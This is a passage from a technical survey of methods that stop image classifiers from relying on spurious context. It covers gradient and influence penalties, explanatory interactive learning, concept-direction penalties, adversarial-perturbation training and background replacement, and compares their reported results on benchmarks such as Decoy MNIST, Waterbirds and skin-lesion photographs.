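The factor $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ shows how a change in each input feature would alter the gradient of the example's loss with respect to each parameter. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to invert for a modern network, and Shao and colleagues leave it out. They sum the remaining expression over the parameters, multiply the result by the input gradient, and penalise the square of the product at each marked feature. Their annotators may also enter −1 for features that the network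 should prefer, but the printed formula squares the entry, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

The method was tested on photographs of horses and dogs, where a network had learned to read a source tag in the corner, and on pictures of plants. To see what each network could use, either the marked context or everything else was replaced with random values.

| What remained visible | Ordinary training | Input-gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
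|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or dog, without the tag | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Only the tag region | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaf, without the background | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Only the background | 70% | 54% | 51% |

On the plant images, the influence penalty made the network rely on the leaf instead of the background. On the horse and dog images, it improved recognition of the animal, but the network could still classify by the tag as well as before. Shao and colleagues count this as a success because 84% is higher than 76%. But only the input-gradient penalty reduced how well the network could classify by the tag alone.

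### Rewarding the right region

All these methods need somebody to identify the context. HINT, short for human importance-aware network tuning, instead starts from a mask $R$ of the relevant region. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, write its loss as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{norm}(\text{Grad-CAM}(x_i)) - R_i\big)^2$$

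where "norm" rescales the map. The loss is lowest when the map is high everywhere inside the region, so it rewards attention to the object. Friedrich and colleagues contrast this with the penalties and warn that rewarding the right region doesn't guarantee that a network avoids the wrong one. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since the formula also pushes the map towards zero outside the region. Its more distinctive demand is that the whole object should matter, even though a beak may be enough to identify a bird.

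### The loop in which a person corrects the network

Developers often discover a shortcut only after training. Explanatory interactive learning therefore treats correction as a repeated exchange, which Friedrich and colleagues divide into four steps:

1. Select: the system picks some examples, at random or by a rule such as choosing those the network is least sure about.
2. Explain: it shows a person each prediction together with an explanation, usually an attribution map.
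3. Obtain: the person corrects the label, the explanation or both.
4. Revise: the developer trains the network again with the corrections.

The loop continues until the network is good enough or the budget for corrections runs out. Older systems of this type, known as active learning systems, asked people only for labels. A person who sees only a correct label can't object that the network got it from the background.

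Researchers have mostly studied the last step. Friedrich and colleagues selected examples at random and used masks prepared in advance, with no person in the loop. Shao and colleagues simulated the person. These experiments therefore assume that somebody has already recognised the context. Participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues often failed to do so from attribution maps.

### Six methods on the same data

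Friedrich and colleagues compared the original penalty with five alternatives. One of these changes the data instead of the loss, by adding copies of the training pictures with random values in the marked region. They used Decoy MNIST, which has misleading grey squares; DecoyFMNIST, which has the same squares on small pictures of clothing; and the skin photographs. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. In the test pictures, the squares have random shades and the benign lesions have no patches.

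| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Training time, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 95 s |
| Original penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 489 s |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 284 s |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,205 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 445 s |
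| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 341 s |
| Corrected copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 179 s |

Every method works on the digits. On the clothing, only the original penalty recovers all the lost accuracy. The influence penalty comes close but takes almost 13 times as long as ordinary training. Shao and colleagues reported a small overhead, but they compared the influence penalty (9 minutes) with the input-gradient penalty (7 minutes), which is itself slow.

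HINT's failure on the clothing is not decisive evidence against rewards, because its $\lambda$ there was only 0.1, compared with 1,000 on the digits, so the explanation term can have had little effect. The researchers chose each method's $\lambda$ by its accuracy on the shifted test data, which a developer in the field wouldn't have, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000. HINT, CDEP and the influence penalty also sometimes collapsed to random guessing during training. The original penalty was the least sensitive to $\lambda$.

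No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, but Friedrich and colleagues found a benefit in the attribution maps. They measured the share of the patch region in which attribution exceeded a threshold. This share fell from 33.2% to 16.6% for input gradients with the original penalty, and from 35.2% to 0.9% for Grad-CAM maps with the Grad-CAM penalty. With CDEP, however, the share in LIME's maps rose from 63.6% to 67.4%. Methods generally improved the type of map they had optimised more than other types.

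The test results suggest that the networks still used the patches. Networks with ordinary training scored 93.0% when the benign test lesions had patches and 88.4% when they didn't. With the original penalty, they scored 94.2% and 88.1%, and with the influence penalty, 94.5% and 80.3%. Pictures with patches may be easier for other reasons, but a successful correction should have narrowed the gap. Neither test contained a cancer with a patch beside it, the combination for which Nauta and colleagues found a steep drop in detection.

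The maps did help in one respect, by revealing a second context that the researchers hadn't known about. After the original penalty had reduced attention to the patches, the maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs.

### Faulty corrections and fewer corrections

People make mistakes when they mark pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with worse masks. An incomplete mask covered half of the square or, for HINT, half of the garment. An arbitrary mask covered a small rectangle that contained neither the square nor anything useful. The table shows the change in accuracy on the clothing, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

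| Method | Correct mask | Incomplete mask | Arbitrary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence penalty | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Corrected copies | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

With the original penalty, half a mask gave most of the benefit and a useless mask did almost nothing, as one would hope. Corrected copies depended much more on complete masks, because the half of each square left in the copies still revealed the label. HINT gained 21 points from incomplete masks after gaining nothing from correct ones, which is another reason to think its settings caused the earlier failure.

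CDEP's result is the most troubling because an arbitrary mask gave it two-thirds of its benefit on the clothing and nearly all of it on the digits, 17.8 points out of 18.2. So most of its improvement can't have come from knowing where the context was. It may work largely as a general restraint on the network, like Drucker and Le Cun's uniform gradient penalty. Anyone who tests a right-reasons method without comparing it to an arbitrary mask could mistake this effect for the value of human knowledge.

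The researchers also tested how many masks each method needed. With the original penalty, masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training pictures were enough to stop the network from relying on the squares, while training on corrected copies required considerably more. In another test, they switched each method on after 50 passes of ordinary training, when the network already relied on the squares. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence penalty, though with the original penalty its accuracy fell sharply before it rose.

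### Rectangles on ordinary photographs

Grey squares are a very artificial context. Rao and colleagues used two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, in which one picture may contain several kinds of object. The rectangular masks around the objects include some background, such as the water around a bird, which affects the choice of loss. A loss that compares the explanation map with the rectangle pixel by pixel also rewards attention to the water in the rectangle's corners.

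They proposed a loss that depends only on how much of the attribution lies inside the rectangle. With $A^+_p$ for the positive attribution at pixel $p$, and $M_p = 1$ inside the rectangle and 0 outside, it is

$$L_{\text{explanation}} = -\,\frac{\sum_p M_p\,A^+_p}{\sum_p A^+_p}$$

The network can satisfy this loss equally well by using the whole rectangle or only the beak. The loss also allows it to use the water inside the rectangle, but in practice attention settled on the object more than with the pixel-by-pixel loss. Enlarging the rectangles by up to 50% hardly affected the results with this loss, but made them clearly worse with the pixel-by-pixel loss.

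Only a few pictures needed rectangles. On PASCAL VOC, marking 1% of the training pictures (25 of them) raised the share of attribution inside the rectangles by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects the network finds, fell by only 0.3 points. Marking 10% worked almost as well as marking everything. Applying the loss at a deeper layer made training up to twice as fast, with similar effects on the input-level maps.

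Networks whose attribution became better placed usually lost some accuracy, although a few improved on both. Rao and colleagues expected the loss, since the test photographs contain the same helpful backgrounds as the training photographs.

To test the effect under a distribution shift, they used a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples in training, so the labels fit "bird type" and "background type" equally well. With rectangles on 1% of the pictures, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, still only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then inverted the rectangles, so that the area outside them counted as relevant, and tested the network on classifying the background. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same pictures and labels thus led towards different tasks, depending on whether the inside or outside of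 the rectangles counted as relevant.

### Training on labels and reasons in turn

*Machine Learning from Explanations* argues against adding an explanation term to the loss. The label term may push a parameter up while the explanation term pushes it down, so the network stalls or settles on a poor compromise. Opposing gradients can slow training or trap it early, but they are not a fault in themselves, because they cancel at the minimum of any sum of two losses.

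The paper's alternative separates the two aims and avoids attribution maps. It inserts an extra layer, $m$, between the part of the network that extracts features, $f$, and the part that classifies them. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Update the whole network in the ordinary way, using the labels.
2. Black out everything except the marked evidence to get a picture $x'$, and update only $m$ so that $m(f(x))$ resembles $f(x')$.

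The extra layer learns to turn the features of the full picture into those of the marked region alone. This works only if that region is enough to determine the label.

The tests used small datasets and very small networks. In one, networks learned to tell drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from drawings of cats, with round heads. The researchers then tested them on the heads alone. After 50 training drawings, accuracy was 58.7% with labels only, 61.6% with the input-gradient penalty and 77.2% with the alternating method. Networks trained on the same 50 drawings also agreed with one another on 92.7% of test drawings, up from 56.0%. With 1,000 drawings, of which only a tenth showed foxes, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers added coloured or grey squares that revealed the label, the alternating method had the best accuracy on clean tests. The researchers acknowledge that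 it still can't force a network to use only the marked evidence, because the label step keeps rewarding any shortcut in the features.

### Masks made by other models

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) needs no human annotator. It fine-tunes vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into small tiles and learn how much each tile should use information from the others. A language model lists visible attributes for each category, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A second model outlines these attributes in the pictures, and the method discards attributes that appear too rarely. The remaining outlines together form the mask $S$.

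The researchers then adjust an existing network on only 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 categories. They compute an attribution map $\Phi$ by working backwards from the output and dividing its score among the units of each earlier layer, so that the total stays the same. The explanation loss both rewards and penalises:

$$-\,\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

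Here $\bar S$ is the area outside the mask. Another term favours the category the network already predicts, because without it the maps improve but accuracy falls.

One standard transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that earlier networks got wrong, rose from 16.1% to 26.1%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings, it rose from 35.1% to 42.3%. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose slightly, from 81.5% to 82.6%. Categories that weren't among the 500 gained about as much as those that were, so the network had learned something that applied beyond those 500.

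Plain outlines of the whole object gave 24.1% on ImageNet-A, so most of the gain doesn't require the detailed attributes that Elisha and colleagues credit for it. The paper's figures for the full method on this test range from 24.1% to 27.8% across experiments, which is more than the difference between the two kinds of mask. But the outlines lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 80.3%.

The experiments also compared the effects of the penalty outside the mask and the reward inside it. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the reward left it at 24.1%. On artistic pictures of the same objects, both terms helped, and the reward helped slightly more.

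A model that generates masks automatically may mark context as a right reason if, for example, it associates ducks with water. Elisha and colleagues deliberately let the relevant attributes extend beyond the object, and give water as evidence for a duck. On the Waterbirds task, training with such a mask would teach the classifier the shortcut that the method should remove.

### Context without a location

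An annotator can't outline the brightness of an X-ray. In 2024, *From Hope to Safety*, by Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, moved the penalty from the image to the network's internal values, called activations. Researchers often find that a property such as "brighter" or "wearing a collar" corresponds roughly to a direction among these values, known as a concept activation vector.

To find it, the developer needs only a yes-or-no label for each picture, saying whether the context is present. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer and $t$ the label, with $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ for their averages. The direction is

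$$h = \sum_x \big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\,(t-\bar t)$$

With yes-or-no labels, this points from the average activations of pictures without the context to the average of those with it. If $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, the penalty is

$$\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

This penalty is zero when a small step along $h$ leaves the output unchanged. The earlier layers must stay fixed during this training, or the network could encode the context along another direction. Like the original penalty, it measures only local slopes.

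Dreyer and colleagues planted contexts in three datasets and used an existing one in a fourth, where collars correlate with non-blond hair. The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on pictures that contain the context. For brightness and the hidden pattern, the mask for the original penalty had to cover the whole picture.

| Context | Ordinary training | Original penalty | Concept-direction penalty |
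|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, hand X-rays | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Pattern hidden in the lowest bits of each pixel value, skin lesions | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp, everyday photographs | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar, celebrity photographs | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The method thus helps most where a mask is useless. It added about 20% to training time, compared with 73% for the original penalty. For this network, accuracy on pictures without the context fell by at most two points. Other networks lost up to 5.5 points, which may happen when the direction that encodes the context also encodes useful features.

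The penalty can also apply to a single category. Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamp to pictures of tench, a fish. When they penalised the network's use of the timestamp for that category alone, the network could still recognise digital clocks, which it identifies by similar features. Two earlier methods that acted on the direction for every category made the network worse at recognising clocks.

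### Can the concept direction itself be wrong?

Many researchers instead find a concept direction by training a linear classifier, or probe, to detect the concept from the activations. Dreyer and colleagues warn against this because the direction that best separates two groups isn't necessarily the direction that leads from one to the other. In controlled tests, they added the context to a picture and observed how the activations moved. The difference between averages matched this movement with a similarity above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, while probes stayed below 0.6.

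Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, raise the more basic problem that a probe is itself a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can learn a shortcut. They first trained a probe to detect a concept such as "horse" from 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 pictures without horses that the probe had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained a second probe to recognise these mistakes, with no horses among its examples.

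On real horse pictures and similar tests for 147 other concepts, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". A normal probe for "car" seemed to respond partly to roads and vegetation. A probe can therefore be accurate while much of its direction represents the concept's usual surroundings.

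The difference between averages resists noise better, but it doesn't escape this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that it usually gave directions very similar to those of normal probes. The cows and camels show why. Suppose the activations are simply the sum of a part for the animal and a part for the ground. On grass, 95% of the animals are cows; on sand, 5% are. The difference between the two averages is then

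$$h = (\text{grass} - \text{sand}) + 0.9\,(\text{cow} - \text{camel})$$

A penalty along this direction suppresses the network's use of the animal almost as strongly as its use of the ground. The penalty is also zero for a network that still misuses the ground by treating grass as evidence against "cow", with 0.9 times the weight it gives to the animal.

Comparing only cows on grass with cows on sand would remove the animal from the difference, but this requires minority examples such as cows on sand. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues get better-aligned directions by training probes with outlines of the concept, but these outlines are masks, which the method was meant to avoid. Brightness has no outline, so for a context like this a developer could compare each picture with an edited copy of itself, as Dreyer and colleagues did to check their directions. The developer would need to know how to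 add the context artificially.

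## Is it better to alter the input than to constrain the explanation?

Developers can use a mask without computing any explanation. If the ground shouldn't affect the answer, they can change the ground in the training pictures and train the network to give the same labels. The corrected copies that Friedrich and colleagues tested are a simple version of this. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues instead alter the marked features throughout training, and argue that this works where a gradient penalty fails.

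### Training on the worst altered picture

Their objective adds a second loss, measured on the most damaging permitted change to each picture:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon\odot m_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The mask $m_i$ has a 1 for each irrelevant feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the change $\epsilon$ affects only those features. It can change each one by at most $\kappa$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second loss. Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations.

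The simplest is random noise. The computer adds random numbers to the marked features and averages the loss over several noisy copies.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a damaging change. It comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to fool a network:

1. Calculate how the loss changes with each marked feature.
2. Move every marked feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
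3. Pull back any feature that has moved by more than $\kappa$.
4. Repeat (seven times in most of these experiments), then train on the result with the original label.

The search can stop at a change that is only the worst in its neighbourhood, so it may underestimate the danger.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead overestimates the worst-case loss. It gives each marked feature a range, from $x-\kappa$ to $x+\kappa$, and calculates the range of values that could result at every layer, ending with a range for each category's score. The second loss then uses the lowest possible score for the correct category and the highest possible scores for the others. If that loss is low enough, no permitted change can make the network give a wrong answer.

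A clear cow on grass has shape and ground measures of 1. If the ground measure can change by up to $\kappa = 2$, it can fall to −1, its value on sand. A classifier with weights of 0.2 on the shape and 2 on the ground gives the cow a score of 2.2 and a loss of 0.105, but at a ground measure of −1 the score falls to 0.2 − 2 = −1.8 and the loss rises to 1.95. A classifier with a weight of 2.2 on the shape alone has a loss of 0.105 whatever the ground measure is. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the first classifier's worst loss would be only 0.127, so $\kappa$ has to be large enough for reliance on the ground to raise the loss substantially.

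In deeper networks the ranges become too wide. Suppose two intermediate values both equal the ground measure, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as unrelated, each ranging from −1 to 3, and returns −4 to 4. Heo and colleagues therefore recommend IBP only for small networks. IBP took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training on the skin photographs, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty and 4.9 for PGD.

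### What happens between the training points

The original penalty can miss a jump in the output between training examples, such as one between the greenness of meadows and deserts. Changing a picture's greenness enough moves it across the jump and raises the second loss.

Heo and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the horizontal position is the signal and the vertical position is the context. The class boundaries should therefore be vertical. With the gradient penalty, a small network learned boundaries that were nearly vertical beside the training points but curved overall. They straightened only when the researchers added strong weight decay, which makes a network smoother. With IBP, the boundaries were nearly vertical without any weight decay.

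Two theorems describe the same contrast for Gaussian processes, a method of fitting smooth functions to data. Each input has a length scale $\theta_j$, roughly how far that input must move before the output can change much. In both theorems, $\theta_j^{-2}$ has the same gamma distribution for signal and context, with mean $a/b$. A small $a/b$ means long length scales and so a smooth function.

The first theorem assumes a perfect gradient penalty, so the slope along the context $x_2$ is exactly zero at every training point. If the context then changes by $\delta$,

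$$f(x_1,\,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,\,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta a}{b}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to". The output still depends on the context, and the developer can weaken that dependence only by making $a/b$ small. This smooths the function in every direction, including that of the signal.

The second theorem concerns training on altered inputs. Let $C$ be the largest distance, along the context, from any possible input to the nearest one on which the trained model has a low loss. Then

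$$\big|f(x_1,\,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,\,x_2)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the context from the training points, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. If the altered inputs cover the whole range, $C$ is zero and so is the bound, regardless of the smoothness.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the first theorem assumes success only at the training points, while the second measures success over a wider region. The second theorem doesn't prove that PGD or IBP will achieve a small $C$. The first proof also uses approximations, such as a $\delta$ much smaller than the distance to any training point, so it supports the general argument better than the exact formula. For a two-layer neural network with zero context gradients at the training points, Heo and colleagues derive a limit on the change in output that grows with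 the squared size of the weights, which again makes weight decay the main safeguard.

### When many features are irrelevant

Heo and colleagues also prove a weakness of training with random noise. Suppose that $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label exactly, while the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear rule for the noisy data then has the weights

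$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{K+D},\qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{K+D}\ \text{ each}$$

| | $K=10$, $D=10$ | $K=10$, $D=90$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the relevant feature | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Weight on each irrelevant feature | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Weight on all irrelevant features together | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The rule can average the irrelevant features, which largely cancels their independent noise. With 10 such features, the average has a noise variance of 0.1, the same as the relevant feature. With 90, the variance is 0.011, about a ninth of that. A large background is therefore hard to hide with noise, because thousands of its pixels carry the same information.

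This result depends on the noise being independent. If training shifted all the irrelevant features by the same random amount, averaging wouldn't help, and the relevant feature would get a weight of 10/11 in both cases. A perfect search for the worst change would also avoid the problem, since it could push every feature in the same harmful direction. But Heo and colleagues argue that, for PGD and IBP, this worst change becomes harder to find or estimate as the number of irrelevant features grows, so they propose adding the gradient penalty to either method.

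### Results on four datasets

The first test was a harder version of Decoy MNIST. Each picture has a digit in one half and a simple coloured pattern that reveals the label in the other, and the halves swap places at random. But in the validation and test pictures, the colour corresponds to a different digit. The other tests used the plant pictures with the nutrient gel, the skin photographs with coloured patches, and about 600 photographs from Salient ImageNet, which has human-approved masks of relevant and irrelevant regions.

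For Salient ImageNet, the table gives relative core sensitivity, which compares the damage from noise in the relevant region with the damage from noise in the irrelevant region. The best possible score is 100. For the plants, the groups are the two categories.

| Training | Decoy MNIST, average accuracy | Plants, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group | Salient ImageNet, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
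| Ordinary | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 54.2% | 60.9% | – |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| PGD | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| IBP | 68.1% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

On Decoy MNIST, altering the input was no better than the gradient penalty, but combining them worked far better than either alone. This may be because the combination kept the gradient on the coloured half small, both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit half. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the coloured half was only 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the gradient on the digit half, so the penalty had suppressed the signal too. With IBP alone, the ratio was 5%, but the gradient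 on the coloured half was 6.7.

The ranking of the separate methods is less certain. When Heo and colleagues varied the settings, the gradient penalty alone reached at most 64.1%, below the 72.5% in their main results, and PGD alone ranged from 16.5% to 74.6%. The combination stayed above 90% over a fairly wide range of settings, but fell to 75.5% when the gradient penalty was almost zero and to 59.5% when the permitted change was almost zero.

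Two of the other tests favour methods that alter the input, because they change images in ways similar to those methods' training. The plant test replaces the background with an average colour, and the Salient ImageNet score adds noise to the irrelevant region. Even so, PGD also beat the gradient penalty in ordinary accuracy on Salient ImageNet, 93.8% to 88.3%. Ordinary training scored 96.4%.

### Fewer cancers detected

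On the skin photographs, all seven methods that used masks detected fewer cancers than ordinary training. The table gives accuracy for five of them. The last column averages the two groups without patches.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancerous | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
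| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| PGD | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| IBP | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

No cancerous lesion in the dataset has a patch beside it, so a network that relies on patches can use their absence as evidence of cancer. This helps it detect cancers but produces false alarms on benign lesions without patches. Discouraging the shortcut reduces those false alarms but causes the network to miss more cancers. The last column changes very little, which suggests that most methods shifted the balance between missed cancers and false alarms more than they improved recognition of the disease. In a clinic, where a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, a classifier with higher worst-group accuracy could therefore be worse.

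The networks still relied on the patches. When Heo and colleagues painted over them with an average colour, accuracy on those benign lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD and from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP. Adding the gradient penalty to IBP gave 82.5%. These figures varied widely between runs, and there is no matching figure for ordinary training.

### Why results on Decoy MNIST disagree

CDEP scored 14.5% in this comparison and 97.1% in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, on datasets with the same name. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) later went back to the small patch used in the original dataset. The versions of the dataset differ in how much of the picture reveals the label and in what happens to the context at test time.

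| Used by | Context | Context in the test | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Square of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner | Random shade | 55% | about 96% | – |
| Friedrich and colleagues | The same | Random shade | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | Small patch in a corner | Random shade | 63.9% | 92.2% | – |
| Heo and colleagues | Half the picture | Colour of another digit | 15.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |

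The original square covers about 2% of the picture. Heo and colleagues enlarged the context because every method had done well on the original, and they attribute CDEP's failure mainly to this change. CDEP had shown a gain even with arbitrary masks, so it may also have failed because a general restraint on the network is enough to overcome a small square but not half a picture.

The networks also differ, which affects the skin results. Rieger and colleagues found CDEP clearly better than the gradient penalty when they retrained only the last layers of an existing network. Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and found almost the same worst-group accuracy with both methods.

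### Penalising slopes over the whole range

Ghitu and colleagues combine altered inputs and gradient penalties in one term. They penalise the largest gradient on the marked features that occurs anywhere within the permitted changes:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

If the slope never exceeds $\delta$ anywhere between two pictures, the model's outputs for them differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. The term therefore also limits how much the output can change between meadow and desert. As before, the computer can sample changes at random, search for the worst one, or calculate an upper limit with intervals.

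On their version of Decoy MNIST, the interval method scored 97.0%, compared with 93.1% for the combination of IBP and the gradient penalty. On the plants, its worst-group accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 76.0% for the combination. On the skin lesions, random sampling did best, scoring 78.2%, compared with 70.9% for the combination. But the interval method depended heavily on the network's design, and its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers added or removed layers.

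Ghitu and colleagues also found that much of the older methods' success came from weight decay. With the best-performing weight decay, the accuracy of the gradient penalty and of IBP on the digits hardly depended on how many pictures had masks. They suspect that in many earlier experiments weight decay contributed more than the masks did, or was at least indispensable. The interval method needed no weight decay on the digits and failed only when it had no masks at all.

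When the researchers distorted the masks, oversized ones did the most harm because they also suppressed the signal, while undersized ones made little difference. Corrected copies, by contrast, had lost most of their benefit when the masks were too small. Whether it is safer to draw a mask too large or too small therefore depends on the method.

### Removing the object or replacing the background

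Instead of adding limited changes to the context, a developer can replace it entirely. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used marked objects to make two kinds of extra training picture. One keeps the object and its label but has a new background. The other, called a counterfactual image, keeps the background but has the object removed and the hole filled in. Its label is "not $y$", and its loss is

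$$-\log\big(1-P(y)\big)$$

If a network gives an empty meadow a 95% probability of "cow", for example, this loss is 3.0.

The method was tested on Waterbirds, with separate results for images with usual and swapped backgrounds. The gradient penalty in this table applies to the classifier's score for the correct category.

| Training | Usual backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 76.1% |
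| Gradient penalty | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Backgrounds replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Birds removed | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both kinds of extra picture | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Both kinds and the gradient penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% |

Removing the bird worked best when a generative model filled the hole with realistic scenery. Filling it with noise lowered accuracy on swapped backgrounds to 73.2%, below that of ordinary training. A hole with the object's exact outline still reveals the object, so in another experiment, which had nine categories, the researchers cut out rectangles.

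With only two categories, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so training on an image of an empty lake teaches the network to treat water as evidence for a landbird, the reverse of the spurious correlation. This may explain why removing birds helped so much on swapped backgrounds but lowered performance by three points on the usual ones.

Training on extra pictures did not always work better than the gradient penalty. On wildlife-camera pictures from new sites, the AUC was 70.2% with ordinary training, 72.2% with the penalty and at most 71.9% with any single kind of extra picture. The best combination of the two approaches reached 74.0%. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but the results from combining the approaches suggest that they correct partly different errors.

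More recent methods concentrate on replacing backgrounds. *ForAug* (2025) cuts out objects, fills the holes, and pastes the objects at random positions on backgrounds from either the same category or all categories. In the training set of cows and camels, 95% of the backgrounds in cow pictures are grass, so swapping backgrounds among cows leaves the spurious correlation intact. Drawing backgrounds from all the pictures puts half the pasted cows on grass, but if half the training pictures remain unaltered, 72.5% of all cows are still on grass. Chang and colleagues' version for several categories takes backgrounds only from other categories. It would put 5% of the pasted cows on grass, and adding an equal number of unaltered pictures would bring the share of cows on grass to 50%.

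Pasting objects onto backgrounds can introduce its own cues. *ForAug* softens the edges of the pasted objects to reduce visible traces of the cut. *Bg-Mix* (2026), a method for electron microscope images, offers both hard and blurred edges. It obtains backgrounds by enlarging the largest area without objects, blacking the objects out, or filling their outlines smoothly from the surrounding pixels. Developers can also generate backgrounds from text descriptions, but *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) warns that these may contain unwanted objects. For example, a generated lake might include a duck, which would make it a poor background for a landbird.

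These methods need only an outline of the object, so nobody has to know which part of the background is misleading. This advantage disappears when signal and context occupy the same pixels, as with a misleading colour. Chang and colleagues suggest recolouring the objects at random and adding shapeless pictures in that colour with the label "not $y$", but someone must first identify the colour as the problem.

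## Does correcting the explanation correct the model?

Many right-reasons methods train a network until its attribution maps match a person's masks. The aim is a network that relies on the signal, but better maps are only indirect evidence of that, so several groups have measured maps and behaviour separately.

### Four measures of success

Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish four things a method might improve. They measured all four on their clothing pictures, where the cue was a coloured square, a type of background or a tint.

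| Measure | How they calculated it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a shifted test | Share of right answers when the cue is random |
| Reliance on the signal | Accuracy on the garment alone, minus accuracy on the cue alone |
| Plausibility | Share of the attribution that lies on the garment |
| Fidelity | Whether replacing the highest-scoring pixels changes the answer sooner than replacing the lowest-scoring ones |

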